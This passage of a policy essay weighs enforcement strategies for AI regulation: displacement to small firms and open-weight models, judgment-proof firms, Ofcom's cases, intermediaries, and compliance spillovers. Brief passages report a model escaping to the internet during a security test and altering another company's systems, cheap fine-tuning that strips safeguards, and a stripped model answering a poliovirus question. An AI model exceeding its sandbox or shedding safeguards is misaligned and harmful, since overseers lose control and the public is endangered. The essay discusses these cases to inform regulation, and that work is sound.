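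Supporters can answer that most small businesses would rather pay for a service than run a model themselves, and that leaving a leading provider usually means giving up some quality. Those are reasons to stay while the provider's restrictions are mild, but the restrictions may tighten, because a developer under threat of a large fine has reason to be stricter than the law requires. Suppose a customer pays the developer €10,000 a year, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something the customer does will cost the developer €15 million. The expected loss is €15,000, so the developer does better to drop the customer, even though 999 in 1,000 such customers will never cause a problem. Some of the dropped customers will switch to a model that comes with no terms of use.

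## The case that enforcement moves risky activity to others

Critics of concentrated enforcement see those dropped customers as the central problem. A regulator that counts violations only at the firms it watches may conclude that the strategy is working while the same activity continues at other firms. The critics want to judge enforcement by the total harm from all firms, which they argue may stay the same or even rise when regulators focus on a few large developers.

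They also argue that concentrating enforcement gives firms a reason to move. In the ten-firm example, the six firms in the focus group face an expected penalty of 33.3, and the other four face none. A violation is worth 30, so any of the six that could join the unwatched group for less than 30 would rather move than comply. If the regulator spread its effort evenly, no firm would gain by moving.

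### How activity leaves the firms under enforcement

Risky activity moves most quickly when users switch to a model whose developer faces no enforcement. The targeted developer tightens its refusals or withdraws a feature, and people who want that feature look for it elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI settles the state lawsuits by making ChatGPT refuse questions about medication doses. Someone caring for a sick parent could switch within minutes to a free app that runs on an open-weight model and get an answer there. The users who leave first are likely to be those who most want the restricted answers, so OpenAI could lose few customers but a large share of the risky requests.

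Rivals can also expand when the targeted firm's customers have no interest in anything risky. Extra testing and delayed releases make the next customer more expensive to serve, unlike a one-off fine for past conduct. The firm then raises its prices or sells less, and competitors fill part of the gap. If it sells 20 fewer units and its rivals sell 15 more, three-quarters of the lost output has moved to them. Suppose a regulator makes Anthropic hold back a new model for three months of testing. Banks that can't wait sign year-long contracts with a competitor that tested its model for two weeks. The banks only wanted a capable model, but their money now helps pay for the less careful firm's next one. The competitor needs enough chips to serve its new customers, which limits how fast it can grow.

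The targeted firm may instead hand the activity to an affiliate or a partner, or shrink it to fit below a legal threshold. Courts often treat related companies as one, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates together, but neither rule covers an independent partner. Suppose a large developer licenses a model to an unrelated company with $400 million in annual revenue. The partner retrains the model for a risky use, releases it under its own name and pays the developer a royalty. SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to the partner because its revenue is below $500 million.

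### Firms with too little to lose

Dangerous businesses can also pass to firms that could never pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such firms therefore face an expected penalty smaller than the expected harm, so they take on activities that do more harm than good and take too little care.

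A hypothetical AI service shows both effects. It earns €300,000 a year before safety costs and claims. Without precautions, it has a 10% chance each year of causing €10 million of harm. Precautions costing €200,000 reduce that chance to 2%. Whoever runs the service must pay for any harm, up to the limit of their assets.

| | Developer with €50 million in assets | Start-up with €1 million in assets |
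|---|---|---|
| Most it can pay after an accident | €10 million | €1 million |
| Expected payment without precautions | €1 million | €100,000 |
| Expected payment with precautions | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| Expected profit without precautions | –€700,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected profit with precautions | –€100,000 | €80,000 |
| Best choice for the firm | Stay out | Run the service without precautions |

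If the €300,000 is the service's full value, nobody should run it, since the precautions and the remaining expected harm cost €400,000. The developer stays out because it would have to pay in full. The start-up goes ahead, and other people bear €900,000 of the €1 million in expected harm.

Now suppose that before any regulator made the developer pay for accidents, it was already running the service and taking precautions to protect its reputation. Expected harm was €200,000 a year. When a regulator begins to hold the developer fully liable, the developer closes the service, the start-up takes over its customers, and expected harm rises to €1 million a year. A larger fine would not deter the start-up, because it already couldn't pay the existing one. For example, a large developer might close a companion chatbot for teenagers after a lawsuit, and three people with €50,000 and a downloaded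 open-weight model might launch a replacement.

Shavell found that firms take more care under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper precautions. In the example, a firm that is liable for every accident will pay for precautions only if it has at least €2.5 million in assets. Under a negligence rule, €2 million is enough, because precautions remove all of the firm's liability. A clear testing standard that protects firms that meet it from liability could therefore influence somewhat smaller firms than the threat of penalties alone. The drawback is that even the €50 million developer would now run the service, since it would not pay for accidents that happen despite its precautions.

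The paper also considers remedies and finds a flaw in each. Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. Compulsory insurance makes such firms take the expected harm into account when deciding whether to enter a business, but it can make them less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions. An insurer might well struggle to judge how thoroughly a small company has tested a chatbot. A minimum-assets rule would exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst accident. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money, but they are costly to impose.

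A regulator can also require safety measures directly, if it knows which ones to require, or extend liability to a wealthier party. That party must be able to control the risky one, as a large developer can when a start-up's requests pass through its servers.

Some firms can also choose to have few assets. An owner who pays out the profits every year leaves little for a claimant to collect. *The Judgement Proof Opportunity*, an economic analysis of firms facing liability, models both such dividend decisions and the decision to go bankrupt.

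### When offenders can choose where to offend

Lando and Shavell's advice to focus enforcement came from a model in which nobody can change groups. *Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location* (Friehe and Miceli, 2014), a working paper published in a journal in 2015, examines what happens when people can change groups at a cost.

The model has two locations, A and B, at opposite ends of a road, with people living evenly along it. Each person chooses whether to obey or break the law, and at which end to do so. People differ in how much they gain from an offence, and they pay for travel in proportion to the distance. The police have fixed resources, so raising the chance of detection at A lowers it equally at B.

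Suppose people can commit an offence at either end of a road, A or B, and the fine is 100. The police raise the chance of detection at A from 20% to 30% and cut it at B from 20% to 10%. An offender now saves 20 in expected fines by going to B instead of A. Among people who gain enough from the offence to commit it at either end, a fifth of those who live nearer to A will go to B if travelling the whole road costs 100. Four-fifths will go if it costs 25, and all of them will if it costs 20.

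Focusing enforcement can also create new offenders. When the expected fine was 20 at both ends, someone who gained 18 more from breaking the law than from obeying it would obey. Now that the expected fine at B is only 10, such people who live near B start to offend. A few who live just on A's side of the midpoint will also travel to B to offend.

For AI, the two ends of the road could represent two developers, and the travel cost could represent the time, money and quality a user loses by changing models. When users lose little by switching, enforcement against one developer sends many of them to the other.

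In Friehe and Miceli's model, focusing enforcement on A is still worthwhile if an offence does more harm there than at B. Their example is speeding, which is more dangerous in a residential area than in an industrial one. Police who push speeding drivers into the industrial area reduce harm even if nobody slows down. Focusing on A can also be worthwhile if many people there are close to being deterred and few at B are close to offending. High travel costs generally strengthen the case for focusing, because fewer people move to B to offend.

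If an offence does the same harm at A and B, and people's gains from offending are evenly distributed, equal enforcement is best even when nobody can move. The strong case for focusing in the ten-firm example therefore depended heavily on assuming that every firm gains exactly 30. Leaving B with no enforcement is harder to justify than a mild focus on A. When people can easily travel between the two, it can be right only if an offence at A does far more harm than one at B.

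These conditions concern the harm from each offence. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, which can make offences more numerous without making each one worse. A given scam message does the same damage whichever AI system wrote it, so the model gives little support for focusing on large developers to reduce fraud. A cyberattack may do more damage if the attacker has a frontier AI system, which is a reason to focus on the companies that make such systems.

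*To catch a thief* (Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das, 2026) goes further and assumes that offenders can move freely between areas. In its model, the offenders in each area share a fixed value of criminal opportunities, so a crowded area becomes less attractive. The best policy divides the police in proportion to that value. An area with 80% of the total value should get 80% of the police rather than all of them. The areas could also be different types of crime, or online and offline opportunities.

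Bandyopadhyay and colleagues warn against using recorded crime to guide policing, because earlier policing may already have moved some of it. AI regulators that use incident reports to choose their targets have a related problem, because they will keep returning to the large developers that disclose incidents.

When offenders can move easily, a regulator may also do better to keep its focus secret. Lando and Shavell want the focus announced, because people otherwise assume an average risk of enforcement everywhere. But if harm is the same everywhere, the regulator should want offenders to assume that. An announcement would show them where enforcement is weak, much as radio stations that broadcast the locations of speed cameras tell drivers which roads have none.

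*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* reports a randomised trial in Rajasthan, India, that supports this. Police stations either kept their drunk-driving checkpoints at the best location or rotated them among three. Where police rotated the checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed in one place made no significant difference. The study's analysis indicates that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and adapted.

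Legislatures writing AI laws have partly removed smaller developers' uncertainty about enforcement by publishing size thresholds, because developers below a threshold know that certain penalties don't apply to them. More of that uncertainty remains under general consumer-protection law, where a small firm can't rule out an investigation.

### The argument applied to open-weight models

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the displacement argument for AI. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, use will move to places where it is harder to monitor. Many countries can't train leading models themselves and depend on open weights to build their own services. If they lose that access, Gomes expects them to rely more on foreign cloud companies, providers outside Western regulation,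 and unsupervised informal use.

Gomes cites several indicators as empirical support, including a smuggling network that the US Department of Justice broke up in 2025. Over about eight months, the network had exported at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The case is good evidence that people evade restrictions on AI hardware. It doesn't show what share of the blocked demand the smugglers met, so the export controls could still have kept most of that demand from being met. Evading controls on chips, which are physical goods, also differs from switching to another model.

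Open-weight models are easy to find and use. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Users who leave a large developer therefore have alternatives and can switch easily. But these models spread while they were freely available, so their growth isn't evidence of how people respond to a restriction.

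Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, which found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This comes closest to the claim because it concerns behaviour under a ban. However, the employees were using the very tools that were prohibited, and the best-known public tools, such as ChatGPT, belong to large developers. The survey shows that people ignore bans, but much of the activity may never have left the large companies.

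None of these indicators compares activity before and after a restriction. In the conclusion, Gomes adds "cross-border API substitution", meaning a switch to models that foreign companies offer over the internet, but does not measure it. The evidence makes displacement plausible but does not show how much occurs.

The paper is more persuasive on why activity could become more dangerous after it moves. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which retraining a model on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, weakened its safeguards. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards usually takes far too little computing to count. But the experiment also worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could retrain through the company's servers, although the owner of a closed model can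 still watch for misuse and cut off access.

The argument also applies only partly here, because Gomes mainly discusses restrictions on open-weight models, not penalties on large developers. People might share open-weight models secretly if a government banned them, but if it fined OpenAI and left those models legal, dissatisfied users could download one openly. The activity would still escape OpenAI's monitoring, but regulators could count the downloads and contact the host. Gomes also accepts that restrictions can reduce risk in some cases, particularly for extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may offset the gain if governments provide no supervised alternative.

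### Why partial displacement can be enough

Supporters of concentrated enforcement reply that displacement is rarely complete. Some users give up when the easy option disappears because the alternatives are too poor or too much trouble. Some firms will avoid a business that has just got a rival sued. Reviews of policing support this view. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2019) covers small crime hot spots, and *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers larger areas. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues caution that hot-spot studies usually cover short periods, while offenders may take longer to relocate.

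But partial displacement can still defeat the strategy if the activity does more harm elsewhere. If enforcement makes large developers stop an activity, half of it moves to others, and each instance there does three times as much harm, total harm rises by 50% even though the activity has halved. In the example of the €300,000 service, harm rose fivefold because the start-up skipped the precautions that the developer had taken.

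Whether AI misuse becomes more harmful after it moves depends on what people use the models for. OpenAI can notice a suspicious pattern in ChatGPT and close the account, but nobody does that for a person running an altered model at home. However, a model that fits on a home computer is usually less capable, and a small company's app reaches fewer people. A fraudster can write convincing scam messages with a weaker model, so the loss of monitoring probably matters more than the loss of capability. For someone searching for unknown software flaws, the loss of capability may matter more, as long as downloadable models remain well behind the best ones.

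## The case for choosing targets by risk and point of control, not by size

If risky activity moves from large developers to small apps and downloadable models, an enforcer can follow it there. Supporters of a third position want regulators to rank targets from the start by the harm each is likely to cause, whatever its size. Where there are too many targets to pursue one by one, regulators would act through the hosts, cloud companies and payment firms those targets depend on.

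Choosing targets by size can mislead a regulator because total harm depends on how often a product harms its users as well as on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users seriously harms one user in a million each year, and an app with 50,000 users seriously harms one in a hundred. The chatbot harms 100 people a year and the app harms 500. A regulator with time for one investigation should choose the app, but would choose the chatbot if it selected by size.

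### Ofcom and "small but risky" services

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, has tried this approach under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers online services of every size. In September 2024, before the safety duties took effect, its chief executive, Dawes (2024), told the government that Ofcom had created a taskforce for "small but risky" services. The taskforce's priorities included child sexual abuse material, terrorism, hate, and offences against women and girls. Ofcom would find targets by looking for risk factors across thousands of services and studying complaints, outside reports and information from partners. The taskforce would usually ask a service to improve first, but would quickly open a case if the service refused to engage. Dawes cited a trial under earlier rules for video-sharing platforms, in which every adult platform covered introduced age verification.

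One of Ofcom's later targets was Undress.cc, a "nudify" site whose AI tools edit photos to make people appear naked. Ofcom opened the case in May 2025, and the operator, Itai Tech, soon blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. In November, Ofcom (2025) fined the company £50,000 for lacking effective age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request on time. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), the regulator made no finding on whether the site now complies, but will keep monitoring the block.

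Itai Tech left the British market months before the fine, so the investigation probably influenced it more than the penalty did. The block did not protect people in other countries whose photos the site's users might upload. The case also concerned only age checks. Ofcom did not penalise the company for making sexual images of people without their consent, which is the main harm such sites cause.

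By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, according to its online safety director, Griffiths (2026). Only two of the providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths explains that much of Ofcom's early enforcement focused on smaller services, the vast majority of them overseas. Some had deliberately incorporated where companies need to disclose little about themselves. In one case, Ofcom fined the provider of a pornography site, fapello.com, £630,000 without being able to identify the provider (Howse, 2026, *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine*).

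A company can change its conduct without paying its fine. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined Youngtek Solutions £600,000 for lacking age checks and not answering an information request, and reported that the company had since introduced age checks on all four of its sites. Youngtek can't be one of the two providers that had paid by October, because its fine is larger than the total collected. It may have cared more about keeping its British visitors than about the fine.

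Ofcom's experience complicates Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's argument in *Global AI Governance* for focusing on deployers. They expect local deployers to be easier to regulate than foreign developers, since a country can sanction a local company without help from abroad. They add that deployers who follow the rules will want regulators to enforce those rules against competitors. Both points make sense for a German company that sells AI software to German hospitals. They apply less well to a nudify operator, who can serve German users from almost anywhere and has good reason to hide.

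### Acting through intermediaries

An enforcer can target a point of control, an intermediary that many actors depend on, instead of pursuing each operator. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Some sites took card payments through companies such as Coinbase and PayPal, either directly or through a middleman. An enforcer that persuaded Amazon and Cloudflare to drop these customers could disrupt almost three-quarters of the sites without identifying their owners. The disruption might not last, since sites can change suppliers, and Mantzarlis found that the sector had already adapted to lawsuits and platform bans.

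Each intermediary reaches a different group and imposes different costs on people who have done nothing wrong.

| Point of control | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosts, such as Hugging Face | People looking for a model or an altered version of it | Anyone with a copy already, and users of foreign hosts or file sharing | Researchers and businesses lose a model they use safely |
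| Cloud providers | Developers and deployers that rent computing power | People with their own machines, and customers of foreign clouds | Less privacy, and a mistaken suspension can stop a whole business |
| Commercial distributors, which run open-weight models for paying customers | Small deployers without the skill or hardware to run a model | Deployers that run the model themselves | Higher prices, identity checks and refusals of legitimate requests |
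| App stores | Makers of phone apps | Websites and software that people install another way | Slower approval and wrongful removals |
| Payment processors | Services that charge by card | Free tools and services paid in cryptocurrency | Lawful but controversial businesses lose their accounts |

A supplier has more control over an actor that needs its service continuously. Someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs Hugging Face, so removing the model stops only future downloads. A company that rents servers or takes card payments needs its supplier every day, and the supplier can cut it off at any time.

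Intermediaries also differ in how much they know about the harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) trace the industry from chip makers to end users and argue that interventions further upstream are blunter. A chip maker can't tell whether a buyer will edit medical scans or undress classmates in photos, while an app store can read the app's description. Curl and Rozenshtein advise policymakers to identify the specific harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For nudify apps, that points towards app stores and payment companies, which can see what the customer is selling.

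Under British law, this can work slowly when an intermediary won't act voluntarily. Ofcom can ask a court to order search engines, payment services, app stores and internet providers to disrupt a service or restrict access to it. But Griffiths notes that Ofcom must show the service is still breaking the rules, so a site that blocks British visitors avoids an order even if it could lift the block the next day. Ofcom also can't seek an order merely because a company hasn't paid its fine. Griffiths suggests changing both of these limits and confirming that an order can extend to copies of a site without Ofcom returning to court.

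The EU can now test the method. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. A count on the first morning can't show whether enforcement works, but later counts can be compared with it. The sites still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and at least two sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Penalties on OpenAI wouldn't affect those two sites. If they run their own copies of Qwen, Alibaba can't cut them off either, but their web suppliers could still take them offline.

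### Reviewing open-weight models before release

Governments can act earlier still, by reviewing a model before its developer publishes the weights. The US government began a nominally voluntary review of leading models in 2026, but the review apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should cover them because they can misbehave in the same ways as closed models. Meta, for example, disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt that version from the same testing.

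Opponents answer that review would be pointless because anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy reports an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer. A government might approve the safe version of such a model while criminals used the altered one.

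MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models by retraining them, and that nobody thinks this makes those safeguards useless. But a closed model's owner can still repair it, which weakens the comparison. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

Reviewers can better answer this objection by removing the safeguards themselves before they test. If the model then gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, the government has a reason to oppose its release, and no later removal of safeguards would change that finding. The objection then applies only to abilities added later by further training. Reviewers could try some retraining, though they couldn't anticipate every kind. Because nobody can recall open weights once they are released, a review before release matters more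 for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release each model according to the evidence of its safety.

A review also needs a way to keep models that fail it off the market. MacCarthy wants the government to ban such models and enforce the ban through hosts like Hugging Face and American cloud companies. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy thinks a ban would still deter most people and companies from using a model, even if it remained available illegally.

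Which of them is right depends on the harm. Nudify apps do more damage the more people use them, so a ban that deters most users would help even if a few still found copies. One determined group with one copy could carry out a biological attack, so a ban that begins after release may come too late. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach companies and servers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China. The US could also require foreign developers to pass the review before selling in its market.

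### Making small firms carry their own risk

Even with reviews and intermediaries, some small firms are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to fear a fine. Texas faced this problem with small oil and gas producers, which could pollute and then go bankrupt instead of paying for the clean-up. In 2001 it passed a law requiring producers to buy a bond or similar insurance, so that another company guarantees payment if the producer can't cover the damage. The guarantor bases its price on the producer's finances and safety record, so a risky producer pays more before any accident happens.

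Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing producers that came under it early with others that came under it later. The timing varied because producers had to comply when they renewed their operating licences, and they renewed in different months.

About 6% of producers left the market immediately, according to an earlier version of the study, and most of those were small. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut oil production by about 4% on average. Violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small producers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), which compares the two years before the law with the two years after. An industry-wide change, such as a fall in the oil price, would probably have affected both groups.

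Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Critics of enforcement against large AI developers fear the opposite shift, toward smaller companies.

The same mechanism could change the outcome in the earlier example, where a start-up with €1 million in assets ran an AI service without precautions. The service earns €300,000 a year and might cause €10 million of harm. If the law made the start-up insure the full €10 million, a premium equal to the expected harm would be €1 million a year without precautions and €200,000 with them. The precautions also cost €200,000, so the start-up would lose money either way and would not run the service. If the service earned €500,000, the start-up could take precautions and still make €100,000.

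That result requires an insurer that can check the precautions. If the insurer can't tell a careful start-up from a careless one, it will charge both €1 million, and the careful one will close too. Insurers could judge Texas producers by their safety records, but few AI deployers have such long records. Premiums also have to cover the cost of assessing each customer, which falls heavily on small firms.

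Texas had another advantage, because producers needed a licence and couldn't hide their wells. AI deployers generally need no licence, and some are anonymous. A regulator could ask app stores and payment processors to demand proof of insurance. This would cover commercial apps, but not free tools or individuals who post altered models. Compulsory insurance would probably work best for apps that give medical or legal advice, because an injured customer knows whom to sue. It would do little about fraud, because victims rarely know which AI tool wrote the message that deceived them.

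Large firms may also pass their risks to small ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells were especially likely to be transferred to lower-revenue companies. After a transfer, wells produced similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged, which leaves a risk of pollution. The data cover four states, including Texas (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026), so bonding rules do not necessarily prevent such transfers. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing companion chatbot to a start-up. To keep the incentive to take care, a regulator would have to make the buyer insure the chatbot's full risk before taking it over.

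### Objections from supporters of a large-developer focus

Supporters of concentrating on large developers doubt that regulators have enough staff to do this. Ofcom's small-but-risky taskforce is part of a group with 202 full-time posts, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025, *Internet*). The EU unit that supervises AI models has 36 people. Ofcom also spends much of its effort finding operators and pursuing debts abroad, while Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that a court can seize. Working through intermediaries reduces the number of cases, but someone still has to establish which of Cloudflare's customers are breaking the law.

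Regulators may also know too little to rank small firms by risk. Even nudify sites, which advertise what they do, are hard to assess. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten of them with an AI-generated photo, and none rejected it for its content. Without uploading a real person's photo, they couldn't test whether a site would protect that person. They suggest that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with donated photos. Someone who alters a model at home to assist with a cyberattack doesn't advertise, so a ranking by known risk will give priority to the dangers that are easiest to see.

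Ofcom still considers size when it ranks targets. When it opened investigations into the operators of 20 more pornography sites in November 2025, it gave particular weight to user numbers, including sharp rises in traffic since the age-check rules began. Such rises can help a regulator find where users have gone after other sites complied. But relying on user numbers also means that a small, dangerous service may have to become popular before anyone investigates it.

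The last objection is that enforcement without a size threshold burdens small firms that do little harm. Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the Act's supporters call its enforcement a paper tiger, while its critics say the Act discourages small, low-risk forums. A size threshold like California's spares such firms from having to find out what the law requires of them. Without one, they depend on the regulator's restraint. Ofcom showed some when it dropped a case against Trendio, which runs 11 pornography sites, after the company provided information about its good-faith efforts to comply. But Trendio still had to go through an investigation, and the volunteers who run a small forum might close it rather than face one.

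## Do other firms comply when one is penalised?

Ofcom's case against Trendio may have led other pornography sites to add age checks. The three positions differ first on how often enforcement against one firm improves other firms' conduct in this way.

The quantitative evidence comes from studies of pollution, workplace safety, price-fixing and company accounts. In all these fields, researchers have to allow for regulators choosing when to act. Suppose a new governor tells inspectors to be tougher, and they fine one factory and telephone the others. If the other factories then improve, a researcher who knows only about the fine will overestimate its effect.

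### One fine and the other paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. Each mill had monthly limits on suspended solids and on organic waste that uses up oxygen in a river, and had to report its own discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations, but regulators fined mills only 24 times, for an average of $48,000.

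Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills were less likely to violate their limits in the year after their regulator fined any mill, allowing for differences between states, years, seasons and types of mill. A fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about 64% in the following year, through an effect common to all the mills. Adding the extra effect on the fined mill brought the reduction to 67%, but that extra effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The other mills therefore reacted almost as strongly as the fined one.

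Their explanation is that mills don't know how willing a regulator is to impose fines. A manager raises their estimate of p, the probability of a sanction, after seeing a neighbour fined and lowers it again after seeing violations go unpunished. Formal warnings that cost a mill no money had no detectable effect. The effect of a fine weakened quickly. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

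The two-thirds fall started from a low base. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, a later paper by Shimshack and Ward (2007), reports that roughly 98% of mills complied in an average month. Ten mills that each have a 2% chance of a violation every month will commit about 2.4 violations a year in total. A two-thirds reduction brings that to 0.8, so the fine prevents one or two violations a year. These mills already had treatment equipment and staff who knew the limits, so getting them to take a little more care is much easier than changing an industry in which most firms ignore the rule.

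Counting violations leaves out part of the benefit, though. The 2007 paper examines how much 251 mills discharged up to 2004. Many mills that were already well below their limits cut their discharges further when the regulator fined someone else. A mill that worries more about a fine leaves itself a wider margin, because weather and changes in the bacteria that treat wastewater make discharges fluctuate. About half of the violations of the organic-waste limit came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the legal limit.

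The main weakness of the 2005 study is that it rests on few fines. Only eight of the 23 regulators imposed any, and the timing wasn't random, so some of the improvement may come from other pressure at the same time. The mills' self-reporting of violations is a smaller worry. If mills had started hiding violations after a fine, they should have reported more of them when an inspector was present, but Shimshack and Ward found no such difference. Employees who falsified reports also risked prison.

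### How a warning reaches other firms

Researchers were able to get around the problem of timing by studying a policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety rules. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. OSHA didn't tell the public about the cutoff. In a region with the lower cutoff, a workplace fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000, but the $41,000 fine was more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

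Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect on other workplaces. The main comparison covers workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, over the next three years. Inspectors normally found about 2.3 violations per visit at these workplaces, but 0.40 fewer if the nearby fine was just above the cutoff, according to Johnson's online appendix. Regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, a 73% reduction.

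That estimate has a wide margin of error, from a reduction of about a fifth to the elimination of every violation. The effect was smaller within a wider radius of 50 kilometres, at about 0.7 fewer violations per inspection.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. This figure is much less certain than the finding that releases help. In a 2017 draft, Johnson found the same 73% reduction but conservatively estimated that one release was equivalent to at least 40 inspections. The difference must come mainly from how Johnson converted the reduction into inspections. Even 40 would be a large gain for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

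The study measures the effect of publicity, since OSHA had fined the workplaces on both sides of the cutoff. It doesn't show that an unpublicised $41,000 fine would have changed anyone's conduct. OSHA also chose which workplaces to publicise by the size of their fines, and only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the cutoff. Although OSHA takes an employer's size into account when it sets a fine, the policy mainly exposed the worst violators. That is closer to Lemos and Stein's advice to pursue the most reckless firms than to pursuing the largest.

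After newspaper coverage of a workplace's safety violations, inspectors found fewer violations at neighbouring employers. Violations of the standards that the publicised workplace had broken fell by about as much as other violations. The neighbouring employers seem to have become more careful about safety in general, or more worried about any inspection.

Distance mattered for pollution too. Dasgupta, Huynh and Xia (2021), in *Joining Forces*, studied toxic emissions from factories owned by American listed companies between 1990 and 2015. They looked at factories within 100 miles of one that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had acted against, where the two owners sold similar products. They compared these factories' emissions with those of factories that were further away or whose owners sold less similar products, from three years before the EPA's action to three years after.

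The nearby factories cut their emissions by 0.026 standard deviations, which is as large as the gap between a factory at the 60th percentile of emissions and one at the median. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant reduction beyond 200 miles. The response was stronger when the penalty was large or the violation serious. Emissions in the two groups had moved in parallel before the EPA acted. Air quality also improved at monitors within a mile of the factories, so managers weren't simply reporting lower figures.

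Inspectors visited nearby factories more often after the EPA's action, so part of the reduction may be a reaction to those visits. The same doubt applies to a study of company accounts. Kedia and Rajgopal, in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that companies were less likely to have to correct their published accounts if they were close to an office of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, or in an area where the SEC had brought more cases. Managers there may hear more about enforcement, but the SEC is also more likely to investigate companies close to its offices. A regulator that makes an example of one firm and never visits the others should expect a weaker response than these studies found.

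### Pressure from people outside the regulator

Between four and ten years after the EPA's action, emissions at nearby factories rose again until the initial reduction was gone. The exception was factories close to a socially responsible mutual fund (one that promises its investors to consider environmental or social aims) that held shares in the parent company. Those factories had cut their emissions by about twice as much at first, and they kept cutting them.

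The factories' responses help to explain the difference. Those near a fund were more likely to change their equipment, chemicals or production methods. Without a fund nearby, companies tended to make temporary adjustments. They sold goods from stock so that the local factory could produce less, or moved emissions to distant factories in places where the EPA had brought few cases against their industry. Each company's total emissions still fell at first, so moving emissions only partly undid the improvement.

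Dasgupta and colleagues couldn't observe the funds talking to managers. They infer the pressure partly from the funds' sales of shares in companies whose factories hadn't responded. Another possible explanation is that funds prefer companies that would have cleaned up anyway. Comparing companies with similar environmental scores gave much the same result, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

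Johnson found a similar pattern with labour unions. In counties where unions were strong, a fine above the press-release cutoff led to 0.46 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within ten kilometres. Where unions were weak, the difference was almost exactly zero. This held whether or not the workplace itself had a union. Johnson argues that bad publicity gives workers a reason to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and strong unions make those demands harder to refuse. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the policy.

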